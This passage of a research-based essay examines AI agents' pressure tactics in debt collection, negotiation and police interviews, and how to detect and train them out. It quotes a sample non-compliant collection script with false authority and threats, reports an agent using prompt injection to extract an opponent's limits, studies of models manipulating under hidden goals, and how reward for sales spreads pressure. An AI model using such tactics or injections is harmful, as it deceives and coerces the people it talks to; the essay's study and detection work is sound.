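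Anthropic's constitution comes closest to filling this gap, because it rules out false impressions created by "misleading implicature" as well as outright lies. But moral minimization can work without implying a deal, so an assistant could follow that rule conscientiously and still see nothing wrong with saying "on those wages, anyone would". Developers should name minimization in their rules, attach the disclosure test from the first row, and include an example in which someone is admitting to something, because an assistant is unlikely to work that case out from a general duty of honesty.

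### One debt, two calls

American debt-collection law already regulates several of these tactics. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 applies mainly to firms that collect consumer debts for others, and largely exempts lenders collecting their own. A collector may not pretend to be a lawyer or threaten action that it can't legally take or doesn't intend to take. It may contact relatives, neighbours and employers only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to find out where the borrower lives, and then may not mention the debt. It normally may not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. If the borrower asks in writing for contact to stop, the collector must stop, except to send a few notices, such as one saying that it intends to sue.

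Regulation F, which took effect in November 2021, presumes that a debt collector is harassing someone if it calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about it. Texts and emails don't count towards these limits, but the general ban on harassment still covers them. The rules on robocalls also cover AI-generated voices, so a collector generally needs consent before using one to call a mobile phone.

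Suppose an agency's voice agent calls a woman about $1,840 on a store card that she last paid nine years ago. In her state, the time limit for suing has passed, but a new payment can restart it. In both versions of the call, the agent first checks that it is speaking to her.

| Point in the call | What a non-compliant agent says | What a compliant agent says |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "This is the legal department, about your case." | "I'm an automated agent for a debt collector. I'm trying to collect a debt, and I'll use what you tell me for that." |
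| The claim | "You owe $1,840, and we'll be taking it out of your wages from Friday." | "Our records show $1,840 on a store card. The debt is too old for us to sue you over it." |
| She says half of it isn't hers | "That's what everybody says." | "I'll record that you dispute it. Your notice explains how to make us send proof, and by when." |
| She says she has no money | "Then I'll try your mother. She's down as your reference." | "Thanks for telling me. You don't have to decide anything today." |
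| Closing | "Just put down $20 as a sign of good faith and this all calms down." | "You can pay part of it if you want to, but a payment could let someone sue you again. You may want advice first." |

The first agent opens with a false claim of authority. The agency can't sue her or take her wages, so the agent's threat to take them is unlawful. The agent uses maximization when it dismisses the dispute. Its remark about her mother is a collateral threat, and calling her mother to discuss the debt would also be illegal.

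The request for $20 is the most dangerous line in the call, although it sounds the kindest. It may contain no false statement, since $20 might calm things down for a while, but by paying she could lose a complete defence against a claim for $1,840. In *Pantoja v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2017), a federal appeals court considered a similar letter, in which a collector offered a discount on a very old debt and said that it would not sue. The court held the letter misleading because it didn't make clear that the firm *could not* sue, or that a part payment might restart the time limit for suing. Regulation F forbids collectors to sue or threaten to sue over debts this old, but it contains no general duty to warn people that a payment may revive the debt. The court relied on the general ban on misleading statements, so an agent whose developer had copied only the specific prohibitions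 would have missed the violation.

A compliant agent will probably collect less from this woman, though nobody seems to have run a trial of the two scripts. The nearest evidence compares AI with people. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using a randomized experiment and comparisons around a cut-off. AI callers recovered substantially less money than human callers. Much of the gap closed when people took over the calls six days after the missed payment, but a year later borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

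The study suggests that AI callers do worse partly because they are worse at extracting promises that feel binding. A promise to pay on Friday is a legitimate thing to ask for, so part of the human advantage may have nothing to do with pressure. Given that advantage, a company can't assume that a well-behaved AI collector will outperform its staff, and it may be tempted to make up the difference with threats. The calls predate today's voice models, so the gap may have shrunk since.

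### What restraint costs in a negotiation

A negotiating agent that gives up these tactics may lose some deals, or get worse terms, against an agent that uses them. In the meeting negotiation in *Inter-Agent Influence*, threats barely raised an agent's average score and deception raised it a lot, which suggests that refusing to lie puts an agent at a much greater disadvantage than refusing to threaten.

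*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI bargaining, measured milder behavior than interrogation pressure. In the study, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which negotiated with one another 180,098 times over furniture, a flat and a job. A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness about one's own interests).

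Warm agents earned more than cold ones across all negotiations, including those that failed, because they reached agreement more often. Among completed deals alone, they earned less. Dominant agents claimed more value when haggling over a price but deadlocked more often. Their conversations were longer, and long conversations tended to end without a deal.

These results are encouraging, but they don't directly show that honest agents do well. Dominance in this study means insisting on a good price, which the table permits, and a warm agent can still be manipulative. The designers also chose their own instructions, so those who wrote warm agents may have been better at writing agents generally. And the agents met as strangers, with no reputation to protect.

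One entry, which its designer called "Inject+Voss" after the negotiation author Chris Voss, cheated by using prompt injection. It hid instructions in its messages, hoping the other model would follow them and reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever an opponent proposed anything worse, it asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best at claiming value, but its opponents' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 12 per cent. The agent that earned the most points in negotiations with several issues to trade prepared thoroughly before it spoke and kept its reasoning private, neither of which is a pressure tactic, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied in the competition.

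Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Profit is the Red Team*, letting an opponent search for whatever earned the most money against a particular model. The search generated variations on the opponent's instructions, played each one repeatedly, kept the most profitable and started again. Nobody told the opponent to deceive, but it found on its own probing questions, anchoring (opening with an extreme figure to pull the other side towards it) and deceptive commitments.

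In one game, two sides divided 100 points and each had private costs of 30, leaving a combined gain of 40, or 20 each if split evenly. Before the search, the opponent earned between 20.25 and 22 on average after costs. Afterwards it earned 39.1 against GPT-5.2 and between 42.4 and 65 against five other models. Whenever the opponent earned more than 40, the other side would have done better by walking away. Where the opponent earned 65, the other model received 5 points against its costs of 30.

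Those numbers are evidence that ruthless tactics can raise an agent's profit. They don't isolate the effect of lying, because they also reflect probing and anchoring, which are often fair. The search trained each opponent against a single target that couldn't adapt, which is another limitation. But the results show that an agent rewarded only for profit will find deceptive moves if it can. The same study points to an easier remedy than copying these tactics. When the researchers turned the losing games into short written rules for the losing model, most of the old attacks stopped working. A principal worried about dishonest counterparts can therefore improve its agent's defences without letting it deceive anyone.

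Models that negotiate well may not need to lie much either. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on business-school negotiation exercises and found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained students. Lie rates varied from about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to single or low double digits for xAI's models. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, xAI's Grok 4 was one of three models that created significantly more joint value than pairs of students. Honesty helps most with creating joint value, so this result doesn't show that Grok 4 would keep its share against a liar. The models tested are also no longer current.

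Many negotiators don't count some of the lies told in bargaining as lies. The American Bar Association's model rules prohibit a lawyer from making a false statement of material fact to the other side, but under the official comment, a client's bottom line doesn't ordinarily count as a material fact. An agent could claim the same licence and say "My client won't go below £7,000" when she would accept £6,500. It seldom needs to, because "My client is asking for £7,000" is nearly as effective and doesn't leave the other side guessing which of the agent's statements are sincere.

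If refusing these tactics costs money, the principal bears the loss, and a developer should say so openly. The loss is smaller than it looks, because money an agent gets by inventing a rival bid comes from the other side, and the principal had no claim to it. A harder objection is that an honest agent may lose to a dishonest one, and only enforcement against the dishonest agent really answers that.

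### Emergencies, rehearsals, orders and police interviews

**True warnings.** A home assistant whose sensor detects a dangerous level of carbon monoxide should say "Get out of the house now. This gas can kill you." The warning is frightening, but it is also true and relevant, so no row of the table excludes it. The limit on repeated requests needs an exception here. If a resident says he'll go in a minute and stays where he is, the assistant should repeat the warning for as long as the reading stays high. Carbon monoxide causes confusion, so his refusal may be a symptom. The exception should cover only immediate danger to life, not anything the agent's principal is selling, and it doesn't allow the assistant to invent a reading.

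Pressure tactics are acceptable in role-play and training when the person knows what is happening, can stop it, and won't be bound afterwards by anything said during it. A union representative who wants to practise for a meeting with a bullying manager can ask an assistant to play the manager, threats included. Bluffing in poker is acceptable for a similar reason, because the players have agreed to a game that includes it. If the assistant, still in character, asks the representative for her real card number, it is no longer role-playing. The exception also shouldn't cover a debt collector who asks for a "role-play" to get a script for a real debtor.

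Research is a harder case, because a study of manipulation may not work if the participants expect it. In nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, researchers explicitly prompted models to manipulate people about topics such as investments and dietary supplements, and debriefed them afterwards. This can be justified in the way deception in psychology has long been justified, with simulated stakes and outside ethical review. That justification applies only to approved experiments, so a company can't claim it by calling its sales campaign a test.

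**A principal who orders pressure.** A gym may instruct its assistant not to accept a cancellation until the third refusal. Models tend to comply with such orders. King reports that the models in DeepMind's studies were most manipulative when researchers told them to be. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic's constitution ranks the company first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users. Such a ranking lets a gym decide a great deal, including which discount to offer a customer who is leaving, but it would not protect her if the gym could also direct the assistant against her. The assistant should offer the discount once, ignore the instruction to wait for a third refusal, and cancel the membership. Developers can also act through their contracts. Microsoft, for example, has a separate code of conduct that binds the businesses buying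 its AI services.

An order to make a threat is harder to refuse when it comes from the weaker side. Suppose a tenant's landlord is keeping her deposit for no good reason, and she asks her agent to tell him that she'll report him to the tax office unless he pays. She is probably entitled to the deposit, but a tenant who had wrecked the flat could use the same threat just as effectively. In England, a court can order a landlord who never protected a deposit in an approved scheme to pay up to three times its value. If her landlord never protected hers, the agent can tell him about this penalty and the date she'll file a claim. That is likely to worry him more than the tax office, and it is relevant to the dispute.

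**AI counterparts.** When both sides are software, several rows no longer apply, because an agent doesn't need sleep or feel guilty about ending a conversation. The rows about lies and threats still apply because the deal binds the principals. So does the row about posing as several parties, since a buyer that hears from three "suppliers" run by one company is misled about how much competition there is. Agents should also refuse to use prompt injection, which has no counterpart in an interrogation room but gets agreement without giving the other side any reason to agree. An agent should relax the rows about tiredness only when it knows it is dealing with software, because someone selling a used bicycle may be typing her own replies late at night.

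An AI police interviewer should refuse to lie to suspects about evidence, even though American police are allowed to. The evidence against pressure tactics is strongest for police interviews, because the experiments were about confessions. A suspect also can't end the conversation by closing a chat window, and asking open questions doesn't seem to reduce true confessions. A department that built a lie into its software would repeat it in every interview, not just in one case, as a detective would.

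Police can use AI in interviews without building such a machine. The criminologists Milne and May see three possible uses: chatbots that take first accounts, live prompts that help officers ask open questions, and avatars for officers to practise on. The British government opened a national AI centre for policing in June 2026 to speed up adoption across all 43 forces in England and Wales. Police interviewing has room to improve, as a 2001 evaluation by Milne and Colin Clarke found significant deficits years after the PEACE reforms.

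Milne and May worry most about sycophantic AI interviewers, which the table doesn't cover because they are pleasant and never push. In their current research, witnesses recall events less accurately and make more errors when they talk to an AI that validates and elaborates what they say. An AI police interviewer therefore also needs a rule against confirming or embellishing anything it can't verify, as the chatbot in the robbery-film experiment did. Milne and May add that officers tend to defer to confident, well-formatted output, and that nobody yet knows how these systems affect children, trauma survivors or people with cognitive disabilities. Until someone does, a department should keep the software away from those witnesses and leave the questioning of suspects to people.

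### Absolute ban or strong default

Developers use both absolute bans, which an agent follows without weighing reasons, and defaults, which it can set aside for a good enough reason. Anthropic's constitution has a few absolute bans, called hard constraints. For example, Claude must never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Honesty is not a hard constraint, although the constitution treats it as nearly as strict. OpenAI's rule against misleading users is a default.

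One argument for treating these refusals as defaults rather than absolute rules is that identifying the tactics in the table depends on context. Whether a sentence minimizes depends on what the listener already knows, and whether a second question is a repeated request depends on what has changed since the first. An agent that refused to say anything that might count as one of these tactics would stop comforting people and correcting their mistakes, which also does harm. It is also hard to defend a rule against lying that would let the man with chest pain die when only a lie would send him to hospital.

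The case for bans is that, without one, the agent has to decide for itself when an exception applies, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an agent has a million conversations, and in ten of them only a lie would save someone's life. Suppose it recognizes eight of those ten, but also mistakes one in a thousand of the other conversations for such a case. It will tell about 1,000 needless lies along with the eight useful ones. These numbers are invented, and even if they were accurate a ban might be wrong, because saving eight lives may well justify 1,000 lies that each lead to an unnecessary trip to hospital.

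Two further harms weigh against allowing an exception for emergencies. People would trust the assistant's true readings less, which may also lead to deaths. And a business or user who wants the agent to lie can claim there is an emergency, and the agent has only their word for it. A ban on lying to people about evidence will probably do more good than an exception, although a developer who adopts it should accept that it may someday give the wrong result.

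The tests in the table require different amounts of judgement. Outside agreed games and rehearsals, an agent should always refuse to present false evidence, bluff, invent deadlines or authorities, pose as several people, or use threats as leverage against the listener or anyone else. An agent usually knows whether it has a source for a claim, and a truthful alternative is always available. A few threats will be hard to classify, as with the photo-storage company, but once an agent has concluded that a statement is a threat, it should refuse to make it without weighing anything further.

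The other rows work better as strong defaults: minimization, paid admissions, exaggeration, repeated requests, hidden steps, discouraging someone from leaving, and timing. Each resembles something an agent might do honestly. A night nurse's assistant has to ask tired people for decisions, and a crisis line may rightly ask a caller not to hang up. The developer should write such exceptions down in advance, as with the carbon monoxide alarm, so that an agent can recognize them during a conversation instead of inventing them.

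## Detecting pressure tactics in transcripts

A company that adopts these rules has to check its agent's transcripts to find out whether the agent follows them. Asking customers isn't enough, since people often don't notice what influenced them. The agent may have more conversations in a day than the staff could read in a year, but software can now code chats for pressure, much as researchers have coded police interviews since the 1990s.

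### Coding police interviews

For a 1996 study, Richard Leo watched 122 American interrogations in person and another 60 on video, recording which of about two dozen tactics the detectives used in each. They used five to six on average, and about three in ten interrogations included false evidence. A checklist like this shows how common a tactic is, but not when detectives used it during the interrogation or how the suspect responded.

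In 2013, Christopher Kelly and others sorted 71 interrogation techniques into six groups, including rapport, emotion, confrontation and the presentation of evidence. To study timing, they later rated the use of these techniques and the suspect's cooperation in each five-minute stretch of 29 recorded Los Angeles interrogations. Suspects cooperated less for up to 15 minutes after a confrontation. Recording only whether a technique appeared in an interview would have hidden this pattern. The confrontation may not be the cause, because detectives may confront suspects who are already becoming less cooperative.

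Blanco-Velasco and Clow used language models for part of this work in *Differences in the Communicative Intent Among Speakers*, a small pilot at Ontario Tech University that compared 20 false confessions with 20 presumed true ones. One model split each speaking turn into units, and another sorted the units into 14 types, such as yes-or-no questions, assertions and signs of listening. The second model chose the correct label 93 per cent of the time, but the training and test material came from only ten confessions, so it may do worse on new ones.

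Yes-or-no questions made up 15.2 per cent of the units in false confessions and 11.1 per cent in the others. Signs of listening, such as "okay", made up 3.2 and 6.5 per cent respectively. The overall association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.12, where 1 is the maximum), and with 40 interviews, a few unusual ones could account for much of it. The codes also describe the form of a sentence rather than the pressure in it, so "Were you at home?" and "Do you want your children to visit you in prison?" both count as yes-or-no questions.

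### From a codebook to a verdict

Checking an agent's transcripts for pressure takes five steps:

1. Define the codes. Each one needs a rule that a stranger could apply, an example that counts and a near miss that doesn't. "Guilt-tripping" is too vague, whereas "mentions somebody's disappointment after the customer has refused" is usable.
2. Label each of the agent's turns with every code that fits, or none, and mark the words that justify the label.
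3. Judge the whole conversation. Some questions have no answer in a single turn, such as how often the agent asked again after a clear no.
4. Have at least two people label the same sample separately, and measure how far they agree.
5. Choose a threshold, meaning how strong the signs must be before the conversation counts as a problem.

Raw agreement is a poor measure for the fourth step. If two raters each flag a random 10 per cent of turns, they will agree on 82 per cent of turns, mostly because neither flagged them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as kappa and alpha, which are 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two raters agreed on 91 per cent of turns, kappa would be 0.5, because 91 is halfway between the 82 per cent expected by chance and 100.

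Agreement between raters depends heavily on how narrow the codes are. De Freitas and colleagues had raters classify companion apps' replies to a goodbye, and alpha was between 0.91 and 1 for every app. Those raters had one short reply to judge and a handful of concrete categories. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), raters judged whole conversations using broader labels. Alpha was 0.61 for whether the chatbot was manipulative at all, 0.23 for guilt-tripping, and 0.17 for "negging", which means undermining someone's confidence with backhanded remarks. A company could reasonably act on ratings of whether its agent was manipulative at all, but a chart of how often the agent guilt-trips people would mostly reflect who did the rating.

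Language models can do much of the labelling if people keep checking them. In *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues had three models label each reply and took the majority view. When all three disagreed about the subcategory, a human expert decided, and three experts separately labelled a sample of about 23 per cent. The test used single prompts and single replies, so it did not cover the third step.

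### What the judges found

Contro and colleagues built their dataset by asking GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write conversations in which a chatbot steers a user towards a goal such as a premium upgrade or a vote in a referendum. Seven people labelled 553 of the conversations. They judged 84 per cent manipulative when the prompt had asked for a particular manipulative tactic, 75 per cent when it had asked the chatbot only to be persuasive, and 10 per cent when it had asked the chatbot to be helpful. A sales manager might ordinarily tell a chatbot to be persuasive. But each model wrote both sides of the conversation, and may have exaggerated how a salesman behaves.

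*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models. Each played an assistant in 1,000 scenarios, talking for four turns with a user played by GPT-4o. A GPT-4o judge then scored each of the 13,000 dialogues from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies. Six distort information: fabrication, fake authority, doubling down on an error, denying facts, obfuscation, and blaming the user's outlook for an outside problem. Five are emotional: flattery, echoing the user's mistakes, false urgency, fostering dependency, and emotional blackmail. The other four are bluffing, baiting with false concessions, pretending to share the user's goals, and "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding a preference behind a neutral manner.

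Doubling down and denying facts never appeared. Flattery, pretended agreement and sandbagging were the most frequent, with average scores above 3. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training penalizes blunt denial but not subtler methods. The zero scores for doubling down and denial are more striking because the judge was instructed not to give a zero lightly. But an assistant can double down only after the user has caught it in an error, and the simulated users may rarely have done so.

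By contrast, the raters for Contro and colleagues found gaslighting in 56 per cent of the conversations written to be persuasive. The models were older, but the definitions of gaslighting also differed, and those raters agreed only modestly on what counted (an alpha of 0.38). Anyone comparing two models' scores on a tactic should first check that both were rated with the same codebook.

The high scores in *CogManip* should be discounted because every assistant received a hidden target and a list of the user's weaknesses, so they don't measure how these models behave by default. The judge's prompt also counted even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the assistant's private reasoning, which most outside auditors can't see, showed a plan behind it. People scored 1,680 of the dialogues too, and after a correction for each rater's habits, their scores correlated with the judge's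 at 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. It seems moderate at best, since the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones.

A code can produce false positives. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for dependency and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its score for strategic sandbagging rose. They think the rise may reflect cautious wording rather than harm. This is plausible, because an honestly balanced answer can read exactly like a falsely balanced one.

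### What the words alone don't show

Minimization is hard to detect because it looks like kindness, and people who read it tend to find it acceptable. Detectors also do badly on rationalization, in which a speaker excuses his own conduct. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) compared four ways of prompting a language model to label manipulation in film dialogue. None found more than 9 per cent of the cases of rationalization, and at best about a quarter of the flags for it were right. Minimization differs in that the interrogator excuses the suspect's conduct, but both tactics consist of reasonable-sounding explanations.

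Detecting false evidence requires information from outside the conversation. A company can check for it because it has the agent's files. Its software can extract each factual claim and look for a source that the agent had when it wrote the message. A researcher who has only the transcript can note that the agent made a claim but can't check it.

Fatigue doesn't show in any one message. "Have you had a chance to think about it?" is harmless the first time and pressure the sixth, but a judge that reads one turn at a time will pass all six. Other tactics also need material from beyond the message:

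| Tactic | What a checker needs besides the message |
|---|---|
| Minimization | The full terms, and who will see the answer |
| False evidence, invented policy | The agent's records at that moment |
| Bluff | Whether anybody ordered the check, and when the result is due |
| Threat | Who controls the consequence, and whether it would happen anyway |
| Repeated requests | Earlier chats, emails and calls for the same principal |
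| Use of exhaustion | The local time, and what the person has said about being tired or upset |
| Posing as several people | Which accounts belong to the same principal |
| Punishment after a refusal | The log of the agent's actions, such as complaints it has filed |

Even with a full transcript, a detector tuned on artificial conversations may focus on the wrong part of a real one. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need little enough computation to run after every turn. The signs of successful persuasion clustered in the middle of real conversations between people about giving to charity, but in the last turn or two of conversations written by models. One probe also counted a friendly "Have a nice day!" as a sign that the persuasion had worked, although the person had refused to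 give.

### When bad conversations are rare

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had assistants advise simulated users on eight kinds of decision, from lunch to emigration. About one assistant in five had secret instructions to steer the user towards a choice that contradicted the user's goals. A language model summarized what the user and the assistant each seemed to want, then classified the assistant as manipulative or not.

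When the detector had to answer yes or no, it missed 73 per cent of the malicious assistants. When it gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers flagged scores of 2 or more, it missed only 20 per cent. A model may answer no when asked whether an assistant is manipulative, but still give it a 3. False alarms also rose, from 15 to 129 among 6,520 harmless conversations. Nearly half of the 129 came from one scenario, about reporting misconduct at work, where an honest adviser also has to talk about risks. The researchers chose the threshold because it worked best on these same conversations, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

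A detector that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless conversations can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all conversations in ordinary use are harmless. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an agent uses pressure in one conversation in 1,000, and that the detector flags 90 per cent of those conversations (its recall) and correctly passes 99 per cent of the rest (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 that contain pressure and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8 per cent, would be correct.

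The same arithmetic changes the comparison between the two detectors in the 2025 study:

| Detector | Malicious assistants missed | Flags that were right in the study | Flags that would be right at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 73% | 96% | 10% |
| Score with a threshold of 2 | 20% | 90% | 4% |

The graded score is still the better choice if a flag only means that somebody reads the conversation. Reading 1,089 flagged chats to find 90 bad ones is far easier than reading 100,000. The score would be a bad choice if each flag automatically shut the agent down or went into a complaint against the company.

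A company can raise the share of flags that are right by looking where pressure is likely, for instance at conversations in which a customer refused and later agreed. If one in 20 of those is bad, 83 per cent of the invented detector's flags will be right. But the company shouldn't treat the number of flags as a measure of how much pressure there is, because the detector flags 1.09 per cent of conversations when only 0.1 per cent are bad. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much, because the company would have to know the specificity almost exactly. If it estimated 98.9 per cent when the true figure was 99, it would expect more false alarms than there were flags.

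### Warning people while they talk

A detector that runs during the conversation can warn the user before she decides. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads the user's conversation with an AI adviser and sends the user private advice. The warden can't block or edit anything, and it doesn't see the adviser's reasoning. Each of 120 people completed four scenarios: choosing between job candidates, granting a coding assistant access to files, picking a business strategy and investing in a fund. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal.

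Advisers with a hidden goal got their way 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. The warden was a weaker model than the adviser it monitored, which is encouraging because a user's own software may well be weaker than a large company's. The warden had the least effect in the hiring scenario, where the 19-point drop was not statistically significant. In 16,212 simulated interactions, with models acting as the users, wardens cut the advisers' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent.

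When the adviser was honest, people made the choice that suited the task 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present, partly because the warden treated a frank discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. Half of the advisers in the study were dishonest. If a mistaken yes and a mistaken no are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only where at least about one adviser in five is dishonest (8.6 divided by the sum of 8.6 and 35). If one in 1,000 were dishonest, the warden would prevent a third of a bad decision for every 86 good ones it discouraged.

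That is too harsh on the warden in one respect, because losing some of those choices did no harm. In the file scenario, people who refused an honest request for access usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. A person can also turn a warden on before talking to a debt collector and leave it off when asking for a recipe.

Relying on users to spot the tactics works badly. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an assistant that used scripted tricks such as flattery and favouring a brand. Participants could flag suspicious turns, but 80 per cent never flagged one that contained a trick. They flagged 4 per cent of the flattering turns and went along with the assistant's steering in 77 per cent of them.

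Warnings at the moment of the trick still helped. People who got them followed the steered recommendations 53.7 per cent of the time, down from 71.7 per cent, but did not report more awareness of the tricks or flag more of them. When people also had to type a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0 per cent, which was not clearly different from either figure. A warning can therefore protect somebody who couldn't have explained what was wrong, and a company that waits for complaints will hear about very little of the pressure.

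A warning should also let the user check it, because a user who can see the wording that triggered it can more easily dismiss a false alarm. The prototype in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* labels the type of pressure it detects, highlights the wording and suggests a possible hidden incentive behind it.

### Counting tactics and measuring their effects

A tally of tactics describes what an agent tried, but two large studies with real people suggest that it doesn't measure the damage.

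*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the Google DeepMind studies, in which 10,101 people considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In half of those conversations the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive.

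A language-model judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. The researchers had tested the judge against 5,401 human labels. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies from the version of the model told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the version told only to argue for a side. But on policy questions, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, signed a petition or gave money. In the other two fields, the manipulative version did better on a few measures, such as reversing more people's preferences about supplements.

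People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those whose conversations contained attacks on other groups or reasons to doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These tactics weren't assigned at random, so the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting. For the same reason, the result doesn't overturn the confession experiments, which did assign tactics at random. Changing one's view of a farm subsidy is also different from giving in to an accusation.

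*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tests existing detectors directly. Its dataset, PUPPET, records 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Each person rated a related belief, such as whether paid mental-health apps work better than free methods, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some assistants had a hidden goal that was either harmful, such as selling something, or good for the user.

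The researchers then ran the prompts from four earlier detection projects on the conversations. The scores for manipulation, lying and unethical strategy had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). A plain rating of how persuasive the assistant was had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.14. When the researchers asked models to predict the change directly, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.46, but the best model's typical error was still about 20 points. That is only slightly less than the error of about 22 points from guessing the average change for everyone.

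Counting tactics is still useful. An agent that invents a recording has done something wrong even if the customer doesn't believe it, and a count can show that a new version does it less. But a falling count doesn't show that customers are making better decisions, which a company has to test separately. The agent may have dropped the tactics named in the codebook and kept others that work as well. This is more likely if developers use the detector's score as a reward in training.

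### Two users who differ in one fact

A developer can measure something like diagnosticity by copying the cheating experiment of Russano and colleagues, with simulated customers in place of the guilty and innocent students. The agent talks to pairs of customers who differ only in one fact, which determines whether they should agree, and the developer compares how often each member of the pair agrees.

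Suppose that an agent sells insurance for phones. Both users have the same phone, budget and way of talking, but the second user's bank account already includes phone cover. She won't bring this up herself, though she will answer truthfully if the agent asks. Each version of the agent talks to 500 users of each kind, with these invented results:

| Agent | Users who need cover and buy it | Users who already have cover and buy it | Ratio |
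|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about existing cover | 60% | 9% | 6.7 |
| Says "everyone takes it" and asks three times | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |

The second agent sells far more policies, so it would look better in a sales report. The paired test shows that many of the extra sales went to people who had no use for the policies. Nobody has to define the tactic, recognize it or agree on its name, so the test can also catch methods that no codebook lists. An agent that asks good questions also scores better, since that is the only way to tell the two users apart.

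The developer needs both rates as well as the ratio, because an agent that hardly sells to anyone could have an excellent ratio and be useless. A high rate of mistaken sales may also come from carelessness, such as forgetting to ask about existing cover, rather than pressure, so a person should read the 200 conversations in which the wrong users bought from the second agent. Transcripts are also needed to find the lies that didn't work, because the paired test can't detect them.

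The test's main weakness is the simulated user. Wachowiak and colleagues ran their four scenarios on models as well as people and found that no single model predicted human decisions well, although an average over several came closer. A simulated customer also won't give in to a sixth request out of tiredness. The designer can tell it to lose patience, but then the result depends on the designer's guess about how people behave under pressure. Yue and colleagues made such a guess when they told their simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time once the assistant hit a weak spot. A developer should therefore use several models as customers and repeat part of the test with paid volunteers.

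The developer also has to know which user ought to agree. That is easy with duplicate insurance but much harder with a gym membership, where the answer depends on taste. Negotiation between agents suits the test better because a seller's minimum price determines which offers its agent should accept, and the simulated counterpart doesn't have to stand in for a human. The developer can give one seller's agent a minimum of £700 and another a minimum of £900, have the buyer's agent offer both £800, and count how often the second accepts.

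## Training models not to use pressure

A company whose detector finds pressure in its agent's conversations still has to change the agent. The company should start by checking what it rewarded in training, because an agent can learn to use pressure if doing so earns rewards, even if nobody asked for it.

### How rewarding sales teaches pressure

Developers often use reinforcement learning (RL) late in a model's training. The model produces many replies, each reply is scored, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a person, another model, or a recorded outcome such as whether the customer paid. If closed deals, payments or approval earn high scores, the model learns to do whatever produces them.

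The invented phone-insurance agents show how fast this can happen. Suppose an agent normally asks customers about their existing cover, but in 2 per cent of conversations it says "everyone takes it" and asks three times. Half of the customers need cover. The agent sells to 34.5 per cent of all customers with the normal approach and to 60 per cent with pressure. The company trains the agent only on conversations that ended in a sale, lets the new version talk to more customers, and repeats. A pressured conversation is 1.74 times as likely to become a training example (60/34.5), so each round multiplies the odds of pressure by that factor. The agent uses pressure in 25 per cent of conversations after five rounds and in 84 per cent after ten.

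Real training is more complicated, but similar arithmetic can predict its effects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how much a behaviour's frequency will change in each batch of training by multiplying its current frequency by its average advantage under the reward and a constant for the training recipe. With only measurements from before RL began, the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards. A developer could therefore measure how often a model uses a pressure tactic before RL and estimate whether the planned reward will make it more common. Making the tactic rarer beforehand has a limited effect. If the insurance agent had started at 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the same rise would have come only about four rounds later.

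Training may make a pressure tactic more common even if the tactic doesn't help close deals. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a toy policy small enough to calculate exactly and found that traits became more common when they merely correlated with what earned the reward. A sales agent could learn to guilt-trip customers this way if its best conversations happened to include guilt trips.

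### Training on users' approval

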